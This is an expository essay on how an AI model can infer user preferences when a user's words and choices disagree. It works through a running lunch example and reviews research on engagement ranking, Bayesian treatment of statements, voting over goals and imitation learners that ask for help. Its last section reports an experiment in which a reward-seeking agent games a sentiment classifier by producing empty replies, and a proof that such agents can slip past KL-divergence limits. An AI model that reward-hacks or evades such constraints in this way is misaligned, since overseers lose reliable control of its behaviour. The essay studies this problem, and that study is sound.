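Experiments can separate some explanations that observation can't. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a user who repeatedly chooses among options of unknown quality and learns from the results. Suppose the options are food stalls, and the user remembers every good lunch correctly but remembers a quarter of the bad ones as good. A stall that is good 60 per cent of the time will seem good 70 per cent of the time, and one that is good 20 per cent of the time will seem good 40 per cent. The user will behave exactly like an unbiased person whose stalls really are good 70 and 40 per cent of the time. An observer who sees only the choices, and doesn't know how good the lunches are, can only guess which kind of user it is watching.

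*Confirmation bias*, the tendency to discount evidence against what one already believes, is easier to detect with an experiment. In the model, the user becomes less likely to notice a bad result as their confidence in an option grows. The observer makes the user's favourite option fail many times in a row. An unbiased user eventually abandons it, while a biased one keeps choosing it. If the user starts out confident enough, the observer can make the chance of misclassifying them as small as it likes by adding more failures.

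The same test can fail to detect a fixed bias. A user who sometimes overlooks good lunches but never mistakes a bad one for good will respond to a run of bad lunches just as an unbiased user would. An assistant would also need a very good reason to give a user bad lunches on purpose. Biechy and colleagues leave open whether observation alone could detect confirmation bias. Their evidence consists of proofs, simulations and experiments with a language model.

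*Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) states a limit that applies to any archive of past behaviour. If two possible worlds would produce the same archive but require different actions, then for any method that uses only the archive, the probabilities of choosing correctly in each world add up to at most one. The method therefore fails at least half the time in at least one of the worlds, however much data it has. Deciding between the worlds requires a reliable statement of preference, an experiment, or a justified restriction on which worlds are possible.

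## What happens when a user's words and choices disagree?

A learner can treat a statement as one more observation and apply Bayes' rule to it. Whether the words or the choices prevail then depends mainly on how many extra bits it takes to explain the choices as mistakes, and on how likely the person was to say the same thing without meaning it. The learner can't check either number from a log of choices.

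### Evidence of disagreement

Social media platforms mostly rank posts by predicted *engagement*, treating a reply or a long pause over a post as a sign that the user wants more like it. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, compared this ranking with what people said they wanted. For each of 806 Twitter (now X) users, they collected the first ten tweets that the ranking algorithm would have shown and the ten newest from accounts the user followed. The participants read all the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

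The algorithm's tweets scored only 0.06 standard deviations higher than the newest ones. Its political tweets scored 0.18 standard deviations lower and expressed 0.75 standard deviations more anger. Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the platform with the algorithm.

The differences in stated preference are small, and the evidence about time comes from other users, so the audit doesn't show that individual people contradict themselves. The participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey. But the audit shows that a ranking can do better on engagement and worse on what people say they want, at least for politics.

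Sometimes words and choices seem to disagree because the learner has misunderstood the words. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) used data from 1,396 people who rated how much seven qualities of AI answers, such as being factual or creative, mattered to them. The same people then scored 29,347 answers from 21 language models. The researchers measured each quality by a simple property of the text. For "factual and informative", they counted numbers and capitalised words.

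People who gave a quality high priority did not reward the matching text property noticeably more than others did. But they gave higher scores to models that other participants had perceived as strong on that quality. This suggests that poor text measures caused part of the mismatch, although averaging the perceptions over many people also made them less noisy. An assistant could make the same mistake with a user who wants to "eat well" if it measured eating well by calories alone.

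Concrete requests were more informative about concrete features. Longer answers scored higher, by 5.6 points out of 100 for each standard deviation of length, although the survey had not asked about length. People who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ones. Their relative priorities among the seven qualities did not predict how much weight they gave length.

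People may also find it hard to put a preference into words. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) had 267 people choose between 13 pairs of lotteries and then write instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them. The language model Claude Opus 4.5 predicted their choices in 13 new pairs, and was right 74 per cent of the time when it had their earlier choices, 71 per cent when it had their instructions and 65 per cent when it had neither. Two of the harder earlier choices were about as useful as the instructions. When Claude wrote a description of each person from the earlier choices, predictions based on that text were right 73 per cent of the time, so a written description could contain most of what the choices revealed.

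The participants did not know which source represented them better. Excluding ties, 56 per cent chose the more accurate one to act for them, which is not clearly better than chance.

This experiment uses people's later choices as the correct answer. That is reasonable for lotteries, but in the lunch example it would assume that the Friday choice reflects what the user wants, which is the point in question. Ellis and Huang acknowledge that a person's true preferences may be unclear when impatience or social pressure makes their words and choices differ.

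### When engagement rises and satisfaction falls

Even a platform whose only goal is to make its users happy can misread their behaviour. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) compare such a platform to a party host who notices a guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips. The guest may want more, or may hope the host will move the bowl.

Their model gives each user an impulsive self and a reflective self. The reflective self wants to see a certain number of posts, n on average, and gets no value from any after that. After each post, the impulsive self moves on to the next one with probability p, whether or not the reflective self has had enough. Otherwise, the reflective self decides whether to leave. Let v be the value of each wanted post and W the value of what the user could have done instead of viewing one post. In the basic version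 of the model,

posts viewed = n + p ÷ (1 − p)

net value = n × (v − W) − W × p ÷ (1 − p)

The table uses v = 1.5 and W = 1, chosen for illustration.

| Posts the reflective self wants | Impulsive pull p | Posts viewed per visit | Net value of a visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| 10 | 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 19 | −4 |
| 14 | 0 | 14 | 7 |

A platform that records 14 posts per visit can't tell whether the visit has a net value of 7 or 1 to the user. If the platform keeps making its content more compulsive, visits get longer until their net value falls below zero. The user's reflective self, which decides whether to visit, then stays away. Kleinberg and colleagues use this to explain why a heavy user may suddenly quit.

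Engagement isn't always misleading in this model, because longer visits are a good sign when the reflective self wants more posts. But the model equates the reflective self's preferences with the person's actual ones, and not everyone would accept that.

### Does choice define preference?

Economists have argued for decades about whether a person can choose something they don't prefer. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed basing consumer demand theory on observed choices, without measuring the satisfaction behind them. His main condition was that choices be consistent, so someone who buys one bundle of goods when they could have afforded another should not buy the second when they could still afford the first. On the strictest version of this view, preference is only a summary of choice, so a user who orders a burger every Friday prefers one by definition.

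The lunch log is already a problem for this view, because the user picks salad over a burger on Monday and a burger over salad on Friday. An economist can make these choices consistent by treating a Monday burger and a Friday burger as different goods. But with enough such distinctions, no pattern of choices would count as inconsistent.

From the 1970s on, Amartya Sen argued that a single ranking cannot describe a person's choices, interests and values all at once. People sometimes act on a commitment against their own interests. Manners can also affect what they choose. In one of Sen's examples, someone takes an apple when the basket holds two but not when it holds only one.

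Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a middle position in 2009. They still judge a person's welfare by choices, but they rank one option above another only if the person never picks the lower one when both are available. They also let an analyst discard choices made under conditions known to mislead people, such as a confusing description of the options. On the full lunch log, neither meal ranks above the other. If the analyst discards Fridays because the user is tired and can smell the grill, salad ranks higher. If the analyst discards the other four days because the user feels guilty then, the burger ranks higher. The method leaves it to the analyst to decide explicitly which choices to discard.

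Part of the dispute is over what "preference" means. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) distinguish between being disposed to choose something, liking it, and judging it better all things considered. The user could reliably choose the Friday burger and enjoy it while judging that salad would have been better.

### One sentence and a year of lunches

Suppose the user tells the assistant, "I want salad every day." The Friday burger could still mean that the user wants it (the *wish reading*), or that the user wants salad but gives in to temptation (the *lapse reading*). If the program for the lapse reading is 3 bits longer, the prior odds favour the wish reading 8 to 1. Observing more lunches won't change those odds, because both readings predict the same lunches.

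The statement can change the odds because the two readings give it different probabilities. Suppose the user would say this with probability 0.9 under the lapse reading and 0.1 under the wish reading. Then

lapse : wish = (1 × 0.9) : (8 × 0.1) = 0.9 : 0.8

so the lapse reading ends with probability 0.53. The statement is worth log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits, which is just enough to make up for the extra length.

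Now suppose the user likes to talk about diets and would say it with probability 0.3 even if they wanted the burger. If they wanted salad every day, embarrassment about their Fridays might keep them quiet, so they would say it with probability only 0.6. The odds are then 0.6 to 2.4, which gives the wish reading a probability of 0.80.

The table shows how the probability of the lapse reading depends on both assumptions.

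| Extra length of the lapse reading | Statement has probability 0.9 if lapse, 0.1 if wish | Statement has probability 0.6 if lapse, 0.3 if wish |
|---|---|---|
| 1 bit | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| 3 bits | 0.53 | 0.20 |
| 5 bits | 0.22 | 0.06 |

A more realistic account of temptation would take more bits. If it made the lapse reading 13 bits longer than the wish reading, the lapse reading would come out ahead only if the user's statement were more than 8,192 times as probable under it as under the wish reading. Few statements are that informative, so a learner with a strict simplicity prior could ignore almost anything the user said about their own mistakes.

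Records of how other people talk could help estimate the statement's probability under each reading. But using them would require knowing which of those people meant what they said, and checking this against their later choices would assume that those choices were not lapses.

### Where a sentence gets its likelihood

A learner doesn't have to make up the probability of each sentence separately. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat everything a person does to guide a machine as a choice from a set of options. This covers a spoken instruction, a demonstration and even switching the machine off. Each option corresponds to something the machine would do as a result, and the link between the two is called the *grounding*. The person chooses option c with probability

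P(c) = e^(β × R(c)) ÷ (sum of e^(β × R) over all the options)

where R(c) is the reward of what the machine would do, and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 the choice is random.

Suppose the lunch user can say either "I want salad every day" or "carry on as usual", and R is the number of lunches in a week that match what the user wants. Under the wish reading, the user wants the Friday burger, so R is 4 if they ask for salad every day and 5 if they ask to carry on as usual. Under the lapse reading, the user wants salad every day, and the two values are swapped. With β = 2.2, the user asks for salad every day with probability 0.1 under the wish reading and 0.9 under the lapse reading.

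The result depends heavily on which options the learner thinks the user had in mind. Suppose the user was filling in a form with only two boxes, "salad every day" and "burger every day". A user who wants one burger a week would choose salad, which gives four good lunches instead of one. With the same β, both readings give the salad box a probability above 0.99, so the user's answer provides almost no evidence and the odds stay at 8 to 1 in favour of the wish reading. The learner usually has to guess the options, and Jeon and colleagues warn that it may guess wrong.

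The formula also treats errors as random, except that they are rarer when more is at stake. Tan and colleagues object to this assumption for choices in general. It is also wrong for speech, because people don't misstate their wishes at random.

Language models already resolve such conflicts, using weights that nobody has chosen explicitly. In the lottery experiment, Ellis and Huang looked at cases where a person's instructions and earlier choices led to different predictions. An agent given both the instructions and the choices followed the instructions in 67 per cent of these cases when it ran on Claude and in 49 per cent when it ran on GPT-5.4. The same user could therefore get different decisions from different companies' assistants. Ellis and Huang say the gap fits known differences in how the companies train their models, but the experiment didn't test that explanation.

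### When a learner mistakes a lapse for a wish

The statement had some effect in the example because the candidates included the lapse reading. Suppose instead that every candidate combines a goal with random mistakes at a rate of 0.1. Each Friday burger then favours "wants a burger on Fridays" over "wants salad every day" by 9 to 1. After four Fridays the odds are 6,561 to 1, ignoring the prior. The statement reduces them only to 729 to 1, so the learner treats the user's words as a slip.

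The obvious remedy is to include planners that can give in to temptation, as Evans and colleagues did. This allows for a lapse, but to tell a lapse from a real preference, the learner needs evidence that the two explanations predict differently. One source is the user's choices about which options to have later. Suppose that on Monday the user asks the assistant to block burgers on Fridays. Jeon and colleagues extend their formula to choices between whole sets of options, so the learner can compare a Friday menu with burgers to one without.

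If burgers are available, the user will order one with probability 0.9. Under the lapse reading, blocking burgers therefore raises the user's chance of getting the lunch they want from 0.1 to 1. Under the wish reading, it lowers that chance from 0.9 to 0. With β = 2.2, the user asks for the block with probability 0.88 under the lapse reading and 0.12 under the wish reading, so the request favours the lapse reading by about 7 to 1. If the learner also counts the earlier statement as favouring the lapse reading by 9 to 1, and treats the statement and the request as independent, the probability of the lapse reading rises to 0.89.

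A missing request is harder to interpret. Someone who doesn't expect to give in on Friday has no reason to ask the assistant to block burger orders, even if they sincerely want salad. A user might also request a block for other reasons, such as saving money. If the user asks for the block on Monday and then demands a burger at noon on Friday, the assistant has two conflicting instructions. The user may be weak-willed on Fridays, or they may be too anxious about their health on Mondays, in which case the request for the block was the mistake. Choices about choices are still behaviour, so the assistant still has to assume which decisions to trust.

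Tan and colleagues suggest an assumption based on *resource rationality*, the idea that people make good use of limited time and attention. A learner would give more weight to decisions people made after longer thought. Tan and colleagues argue that this could avoid the problem that a simplicity prior can't solve, because it limits which mistakes the learner treats as likely. The learner would probably favour a plan made on Monday over an order placed in a hurry on Friday. But a quick choice can also reflect experience, and someone who has eaten a burger every Friday for a year may not need to think about it again.

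Users' considered answers aren't always better than their choices by other standards. Milli and colleagues simulated a timeline for each participant using the ten tweets they most wanted out of roughly twenty they had rated. These timelines contained less anger and less partisan content than the engagement timelines, but nearly all the reduction in partisanship came from removing tweets by political opponents. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. With so few tweets to choose from, the simulation may not show what a full platform would do, but it suggests that people want some political hostility on reflection as well as on impulse.

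### When a learner mistakes politeness for a wish

Words can also mislead. *Alignment Revisited* (2025), whose own experiments concern language models, summarises economic research showing that stated preferences tend to reflect ideals and socially desirable answers. The lunch user may say "I want salad every day" because a colleague has just given up meat, or because the company's health adviser asked the question.

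In principle, the learner can handle this by giving the sentence a higher probability under the wish reading. Suppose a user talking to the health adviser would say it with probability 0.8 even if they wanted the burger, and 0.95 if they wanted salad. The statement then raises the probability of the lapse reading only from 0.11 to 0.13. An awkward admission to the same adviser would be stronger evidence. If the user says "I want the burger" with probability 0.2 under the wish reading and 0.05 under the lapse reading, the probability of the wish reading rises from 0.89 to 0.97.

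An answer that nearly everyone gives is little help in distinguishing one person's preferences from another's. In the data that Chen and colleagues used, people rated the importance of helpful answers at 90 out of 100 on average, and that of factual answers at 89. The researchers therefore looked at which qualities each person had rated above their own average. An assistant could similarly ask the user to rank health against taste and price instead of asking whether health matters.

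To apply the remedy, the learner must know who was listening and how much that changed what the user said, which it can't infer from the user's lunch choices. Comparing what the user says in private with what they say in company would help, but people may also want to make a good impression on an assistant, especially if they think their employer can read the conversation.

### When a repeated statement counts too many times

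If the user says "I want salad every day" on three different days, a learner that treats the statements as independent multiplies the odds of the lapse reading by nine each time, moving them from 8 to 1 against to about 91 to 1 in favour. But the user may just be repeating themselves, and someone who said it to be polite the first time will probably do so again.

Chen and colleagues provide some evidence of how consistent people are. Participants rated how much qualities such as creativity had mattered in each choice of answer. Across two random halves of the same person's conversations, these ratings had correlations of 0.55 to 0.76. The researchers also used the scores to estimate how much weight each person gave to features such as length, and these estimates had an average correlation of only 0.02. Most of this difference is probably due to the small amount of data, since a typical participant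 had six conversations. But it shows that people can explain their choices consistently even when there is almost no way to check the explanations against those choices.

The learner can avoid overcounting repeated statements by allowing for the chance that some are automatic. Suppose each statement after the first is an automatic repeat with probability 0.8 and a fresh statement otherwise. The user then repeats the statement with probability 0.98 under the lapse reading and 0.82 under the wish reading. Each repeat adds about 0.26 bits of evidence instead of 3.17, so about twelve repeats together provide as much evidence as the first statement.

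The repetition rate is another assumption, and a constant rate is clearly too simple. A user who repeats a statement within one conversation probably hasn't given the assistant any new evidence, but a user who repeats it a year later, in a new job with new colleagues, probably has.

### When the average suits neither reading

After the first statement, the assistant gives the lapse reading probability 0.53 and the wish reading 0.47. If it averaged the best lunch under each reading, it would order slightly less than half a burger. That would disappoint a user who was looking forward to one, and it would still be a lapse for a user trying to stop.

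A better method is to take a weighted average of the readings' scores for each option. Suppose each reading gives its preferred meal a score of 1, the other meal 0 and half a burger 0.2. Salad then averages 0.53, the full burger 0.47 and the half burger 0.2, so the assistant orders salad.

This requires scores from different readings to be comparable. If missing a wanted burger matters twice as much to the user as a lapse does, the burger's average score is 0.94 and the assistant should order it instead. Behaviour doesn't show how much more one matters than the other, because doubling all the scores in a utility function leaves the preferred choices unchanged. A designer can rescale every reading's scores to run from 0 to 1, but this assumes that the stakes are equal under both readings.

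Averaging the scores can also favour a compromise. If the canteen sells a chicken wrap that scores 0.6 under both readings, the assistant will order the wrap every Friday. This is sensible for a single lunch because it avoids a bad meal if the assistant picks the wrong reading. Over a year, however, the user would never get the Friday lunch they most wanted, whichever reading is correct. The probabilities of the two readings would also stay at 0.53 and 0.47 unless the user complained.

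### When the learner shapes the choices it learns from

Suppose the assistant orders a burger every Friday and the user can change the order but rarely bothers. A user who wants the burger keeps it with probability 0.95, and one who would have picked salad keeps it with probability 0.90. Each accepted burger then provides 0.08 bits of evidence that the user prefers burgers, or about 4 bits over 50 Fridays. If the assistant treated these as free choices with a noise rate of 0.1, it would count about 158 bits and become certain that the user prefers burgers, mostly because of its own orders.

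The learner can reduce this error by recording what it offered and how easily the user could have refused. It could also leave some Fridays without a standing order. Milli and colleagues used the tweets in date order for a similar purpose, since the ranking algorithm had not selected them. But the algorithm still influenced that comparison, because people tend to follow accounts it has shown them, and those accounts then appear in the date-ordered timeline. Writers may also produce more of whatever the algorithm promotes.

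Another option is to use only choices the user made before the assistant arrived, as in Kosoy's PreDCA, but the assistant may then serve tastes the user has outgrown. People change deliberately, for example by trying a kind of food until they enjoy it. They also adapt to whatever is available, which Tan and colleagues find worrying in addictive or oppressive surroundings. To tell acceptable changes from manipulation, the learner needs a standard for how preferences should form, and Tan and colleagues note that there is no obvious one.

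### Are preferences the right target?

The calculation for the lunch user assumes that either the wish reading or the lapse reading is correct. Tan and colleagues argue that when people have to choose, they often construct a preference from several values that may not share a common scale. They propose a three-stage model in which the person evaluates the options by each value separately, weighs the values against one another as far as possible, and then acts. The user might judge the salad healthier and the burger more enjoyable without a settled way to trade health against enjoyment.

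A person may prefer neither of two options without finding them equally good, which Tan and colleagues call a *preferential gap*. One way to tell a gap from a tie is to improve one option slightly. If salad and a burger were tied, adding a free coffee to the salad should make the user choose it. With a gap, the user might be as torn as before. "I want salad every day" then expresses only one of the user's values, and there may be no correct answer to whether the Friday burger is a wish or a lapse. A learner could add this possibility as another candidate program, but a utility function that gives every meal a single number can't represent it.

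Partly for this reason, Tan and colleagues reject preferences as the final target for a general-purpose assistant. They think it should instead follow standards for what a good assistant does. Such an assistant would not claim to be certain about what a person wants. When a choice is hard, it would help the person make an informed decision without pretending to know which option is best. It would also recognise that someone's values can take priority over their immediate requests, and respect other people's interests.

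In their view, much training already works this way. When people compare two answers from a language model, they usually judge which is more helpful or truthful, and these judgements help the system learn a standard rather than any one person's wishes. Milli and colleagues tried a simple version of an added standard in their simulated timeline. When a user rated several tweets equally, the ranking put those less hostile to political opponents first. This greatly reduced the hostile content without showing users more tweets from their own side.

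An assistant that follows such a standard still has to infer the user's preferences, as Tan and colleagues acknowledge. The standard alone also doesn't settle the lunch order. An assistant that puts the user's values ahead of their immediate requests might refuse the Friday burger, while one that respects the user's autonomy would order it. Tan and colleagues want everyone affected to negotiate the standards. That may work for questions such as how assistants should treat third parties, but a user might reasonably object to other people deciding how firmly an assistant should enforce that user's diet.

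## When should the learner act on the mixture, and when should it ask?

An assistant that has weighted its candidate programs can use the weights to order lunch in at least three ways. It can imitate the user, ordering each meal with the probability the mixture gives it, but this repeats the user's mistakes. It can order the meal with the highest weighted sum of the goal programs' scores. This could correct some of those mistakes, but the sum depends on the units of the scores and on whose beliefs the assistant uses. Or it can order only what every well-supported candidate allows and ask the user about the rest. This has the best guarantees, though their constants are very poor, and it takes up the user's time.

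### Adding up utilities

Suppose an assistant has two goal programs left. "Eat something light" has weight 0.8 and gives salad 1 point and a burger 0. "Save money" has weight 0.2 and gives a meal one point for every pound it saves. On Fridays the burger is £2 cheaper than the salad, so the totals are

salad: 0.8 × 1 = 0.8

burger: 0.2 × 2 = 0.4

and the assistant orders salad. If the second program counts pence instead of pounds, the burger's total is 40 and the assistant orders the burger. Both versions predict the same lunches, so no log can show which unit is right.

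Oesterheld's proposed posterior-weighted average of utility functions has the same problem. He mostly sets the problem aside, but notes that limiting utilities to a range such as 0 to 1 would allow normalisation and avoid infinite values.

Without such a limit, a simplicity prior makes things worse. If "multiply every score by a million" takes 10 bits to write, adding it to a goal program divides the program's weight by about a thousand and multiplies its scores by a million. The new program then contributes about a thousand times as much to the total as the original. Larger multipliers take few extra bits, so candidates with almost no weight can dominate the total.

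The learner can't infer the scale of the reward from how reliably the user avoids serious mistakes, because β and the reward appear only as a product in the noisy-choice formula used for the user's statements. A user with doubled scores and half the β makes each choice with the same probability.

### Voting by weight

Ecoffet and Lehman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, face the same difficulty with moral theories. Their agent has some degree of belief in each theory, but utilitarian and rule-based theories have no obvious common unit. They suggest adding up the scores of theories that are comparable and holding a vote among the rest. Each theory's influence should depend on how much the agent believes it, not on how large its scores are.

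In *variance voting*, the agent shifts and rescales each goal's scores so that all the goals' scores vary by the same amount on average. Suppose the two goals in the lunch example have weights 0.6 and 0.4, and the meals cost the same as each other from Monday to Thursday. After rescaling, the goal of eating something light gives salad +1 and the burger −1 every day. The goal of saving money matters only on Fridays, when it gives the burger about +2.24 and salad −2.24. After weighting, the burger's score from saving money on Friday is 0.89, and salad's score from eating light is 0.6, so the assistant orders a burger on Friday and salad on the other days. These choices are the same whether cost is measured in pounds or pence.

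The result can still depend on meals that nobody would order. If the daily menu also includes a lobster that costs £30 more than the salad and is no lighter than the burger, most of the variation in the money-saving scores comes from the lobster. After rescaling, the £2 difference between salad and burger hardly counts, so the assistant switches to salad on Fridays.

*Nash voting* instead gives each theory an equal budget of votes to use over a series of decisions, and weights those votes by the agent's belief in the theory. Ecoffet and Lehman found it more resistant to irrelevant options, but they also found that the votes often failed to settle into a stable equilibrium. A theory with more at stake gets no more votes, and an option that no theory ranks first can't win, even if it is a good compromise. For example, the agent would never order a chicken wrap that came second under every reading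 of the user's preferences.

No deterministic voting rule avoids every such flaw. Ecoffet and Lehman cite Arrow's impossibility theorem, under which a rule must give one voter all the power if it never picks an option that every voter ranks below another and never changes its choice because of an irrelevant option. A designer must therefore decide which flaw matters least. For lunches, a rule that can choose the compromise wrap seems preferable, which favours variance voting.

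### The user's utility and the assistant's beliefs

Even with a correct utility function at the correct scale, the learner must still choose whose beliefs to use when calculating expected utility. In the forum post *Policy Alignment*, Abram Demski argues that maximising a person's utility according to the machine's beliefs can differ from doing what the person would want the machine to do.

Suppose a good falafel scores 1 for the user, salad scores 0.5 and food poisoning scores −10. The assistant gives the new falafel stand a 1 per cent chance of making the user ill, so falafel has an expected score of 0.89 and looks better than salad. The user has heard bad things about the stand and puts the chance at 20 per cent, which makes falafel's expected score −1.2. An assistant that maximises the user's expected utility using its own probabilities orders falafel. One that follows Demski's proposal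 uses the user's probabilities and orders salad. In his version, there is no time to test who is right.

The proposal also avoids an ambiguity that arises even when people are perfectly rational. An observer can't tell from behaviour whether someone thinks an event is very unlikely or cares very little about its consequences. A user who ignores the canteen's hygiene notices might trust the kitchen or might not mind getting ill. The assistant needs only the combination of belief and utility to predict what the user would approve, and it can infer that combination from behaviour. It would still have to separate the user's considered view from their mistakes.

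One objection is that people's beliefs are often less accurate than the assistant's. A commenter on the post argues that an AI that knows the winning lottery numbers should buy the ticket, even if its owner, who doesn't know this, would disapprove. Demski replies that an owner who thinks the AI is well calibrated about lotteries will approve of a policy of buying tickets in such cases, while an owner who doubts this has good reason not to want it to act on those beliefs. The reply is strongest when the assistant could be wrong in ways it can't detect, as it could be if its posterior rests on a poor set of candidates. When the assistant does know better but can't explain why, the user loses something if it holds back. Demski also admits that the assistant must use its own beliefs to estimate the user's, and that those estimates may be bad.

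### Acting where the candidates agree

Imitation needs neither a common scale nor an opinion about the user's beliefs. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, make it cautious by giving the learner a rule for when to hand over to the person it imitates:

1. Rank the candidate policies by posterior weight. Keep a policy if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all the policies above it.
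2. For each action, take the lowest probability that any of the kept policies gives it.
3. Act with those probabilities. They add up to less than one if the policies disagree, and with the remaining probability, let the person choose.
4. Update the weights only on what the person chose.

The table applies this rule to the lunch log, with α = 0.01 and the earlier weights for the coin flip, "always salad", the Friday rule and the lookup table.

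| Day | Order salad | Order a burger | Ask the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday, after 10 days | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Friday, after 10 days | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Monday, after 20 days | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Friday, after 20 days | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

After 20 days the learner has dropped the coin flip and the lookup table. The remaining two rules agree about Mondays, so it no longer asks then. It still asks on most Fridays, because "always salad" has a weight of 0.02 and just stays in the set. One more answer of "burger" removes it. (The learner orders a burger on one Monday in ten because the Friday rule includes a noise rate of 0.1, and a faithful imitator copies the slips too.)

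The method also deals well with the Friday rule and the rule that counts salads. Their relative weights, 0.8 and 0.2, don't change in ordinary weeks, and the learner never asks in those weeks. On the Friday after the first Monday holiday, it asks with probability 0.8. An imitator that followed the whole mixture would not ask, and would order a burger with probability 0.74.

### How good are the guarantees?

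Let w be the prior weight of the person's true policy. Cohen and colleagues prove that the true policy stays in the set at every step with probability at least 1 − α/w. As long as it does, the lowest probability that any policy in the set gives an action can't exceed the true policy's, so the learner is never more likely than the person to choose that action by itself. Including the times it asks, its chance of taking any particular action on a given day is at most double the person's, so an assistant won't order peanuts for a user who would never order them.

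Over a long record these factors can multiply, and small deviations can lead to situations the person would never have reached. A separate theorem covers whole sequences of events. If something would have been extremely unlikely with the person in charge, it is also unlikely with the learner in charge, although its probability may shrink far more slowly. The theorem assumes that the person and the world react to an action in the same way whoever chose it. This assumption could easily fail for lunch, since a user may put up with a salad from the assistant that they wouldn't have ordered themselves.

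The bound on asking concerns the probability of asking at each step. With A possible actions, the expected sum of the cubes of these probabilities, over an unlimited future, is at most

A × (24/w + 12) ÷ α³

The learner may keep asking for ever, but less and less often. The constant in the limit is too large to be useful in ordinary use. The Friday rule is 12 bits long, so w is 1/4,096, and keeping it in the set with 99 per cent probability requires an α of about 2.4 in a million, which puts the limit at around 10²². Even if the assistant asked every day over a working life of 10,000 lunches, the sum couldn't exceed 10,000. Cohen and colleagues suggest watching the person for a while first and using the resulting posterior as the prior. After 20 days the Friday rule has a weight of 0.98, which lowers the limit to about 80 million.

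In a simulation, the learner did much better than its bound. It chose among about half a million candidate policies to imitate a travel agent who picks restaurant features for three fussy clients. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked an average of 487 times per run, and no client ever quit. Only about three in eight steps involved a client, so it asked on about 4 per cent of the steps that required a decision. The true policy was one of the candidates, which is the assumption behind all the theorems.

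Cohen and colleagues call this assumption infeasible in many realistic settings. If it fails, the learner may stop asking too soon. In Grünwald and van Ommen's coin-toss example, two candidates are equally wrong, but one often gets far more weight than the other. A learner with α = 0.01 would then keep only that candidate, find no disagreement and act with complete confidence. The designer also has to set α well below the prior weight of an unknown policy, and Cohen and colleagues give no general advice on how to do that.

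Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, use no prior over policies. Their learner asks a mentor for help when the current situation is too different from those it has already seen. They prove that both the number of questions and the total shortfall compared with the mentor grow more slowly than time, even when some mistakes are permanent and no situation ever repeats exactly. In their setting the learner needs some such help, because an untried action might be very good or disastrous and it has no other way to tell which.

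The method needs a measure of how similar two situations are, which plays much the same role as the reference language does for a simplicity prior. If the measure ignores public holidays, the Friday after a Monday holiday looks like any other, and the assistant won't ask. The bound also weakens quickly as situations take more numbers to describe. With n numbers, it grows with the (2n + 1)/(2n + 2) power of time. Ignoring constants, the bound on the shortfall over 10,000 lunches is about 1,000 if one number describes each situation and about 4,600 if it takes five.

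### Simple behaviour that the person would never show

A learner that imitates by sampling from the full mixture, and never asks, will usually behave sensibly because the odd candidates have little weight. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that the danger comes from combining the imitator with a second system that maximises a reward. Developers of language models commonly do this. They train a model to predict human text, then use reinforcement learning to raise its reward while penalising it for moving too far from the predictive model.

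The penalty is usually the *KL divergence*, which measures how much evidence, on average, the new policy's actions give that they came from it rather than from the old policy. The divergence is large if the new policy often does something to which the old one gave almost no probability. If the old policy were the person's own, a small KL divergence would keep rare actions rare. But the old policy is only a model of the person, and training limits the divergence in the other direction, by making the model give enough probability to whatever the person does. The model can still give some probability to things the person would never do.

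The proof shows that a Bayesian imitator has to leave such room. Any candidate, such as the Friday rule, can be altered by adding the clause "until the canteen first closes for snow, and from then on, whatever earns the most reward". If the clause takes 15 bits, the altered program starts with 1/32,768 of the original's weight. Both programs make the same predictions until that closure, so no data from before it changes the ratio. A system that seeks reward can wait for the closure and then act as the altered program does. Its total divergence from the mixture is at most about 15 bits, however long it continues.

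In the theorem, the length of the clause depends on how many bits it takes to describe the reward, the triggering event and a quantity related to the mixture's predictions. The amount of training data matters only because more data leaves fewer simple events that have never happened. The complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. So a safe limit on divergence must stay tight even after an enormous amount of training.

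Cohen and colleagues tested part of this argument with Mixtral, an open language model from 2023. One copy played a student, and an agent based on another copy played a teacher. The agent earned reward when an automatic classifier judged the student's replies to be positive, and it could diverge from the original model by at most 10 or 20 nats over a whole conversation. With 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then also said nothing, and the classifier scored each empty reply as neutral, which earned half a point. The agent switched from double to single spacing to fit more empty replies into the conversation. Most of the divergence came from the first few silences, after which the original model also predicted more silence. With 10 nats, the agent shifted toward the same behaviour, but less successfully.

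A budget of 10 nats corresponds to a factor of about 22,000. Cohen and colleagues find it implausible that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. If they are right, the agent stayed close to the model but moved much further from the people the model had learned from. In pairwise comparisons, GPT-3.5 chose the original model's transcript over the 20-nat agent's 89 per cent of the time.

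The experiment was small, with one type of conversation and six trained agents, after the researchers discarded a seventh that had not learned enough. Mixtral is not a Bayesian imitator. The experiment also doesn't test the claim that high-reward policies are generally simple, since silence is simple for reasons mostly unrelated to its reward. But it shows a reward-seeking system pushing a good predictor of people into a simple pattern that people rarely show.

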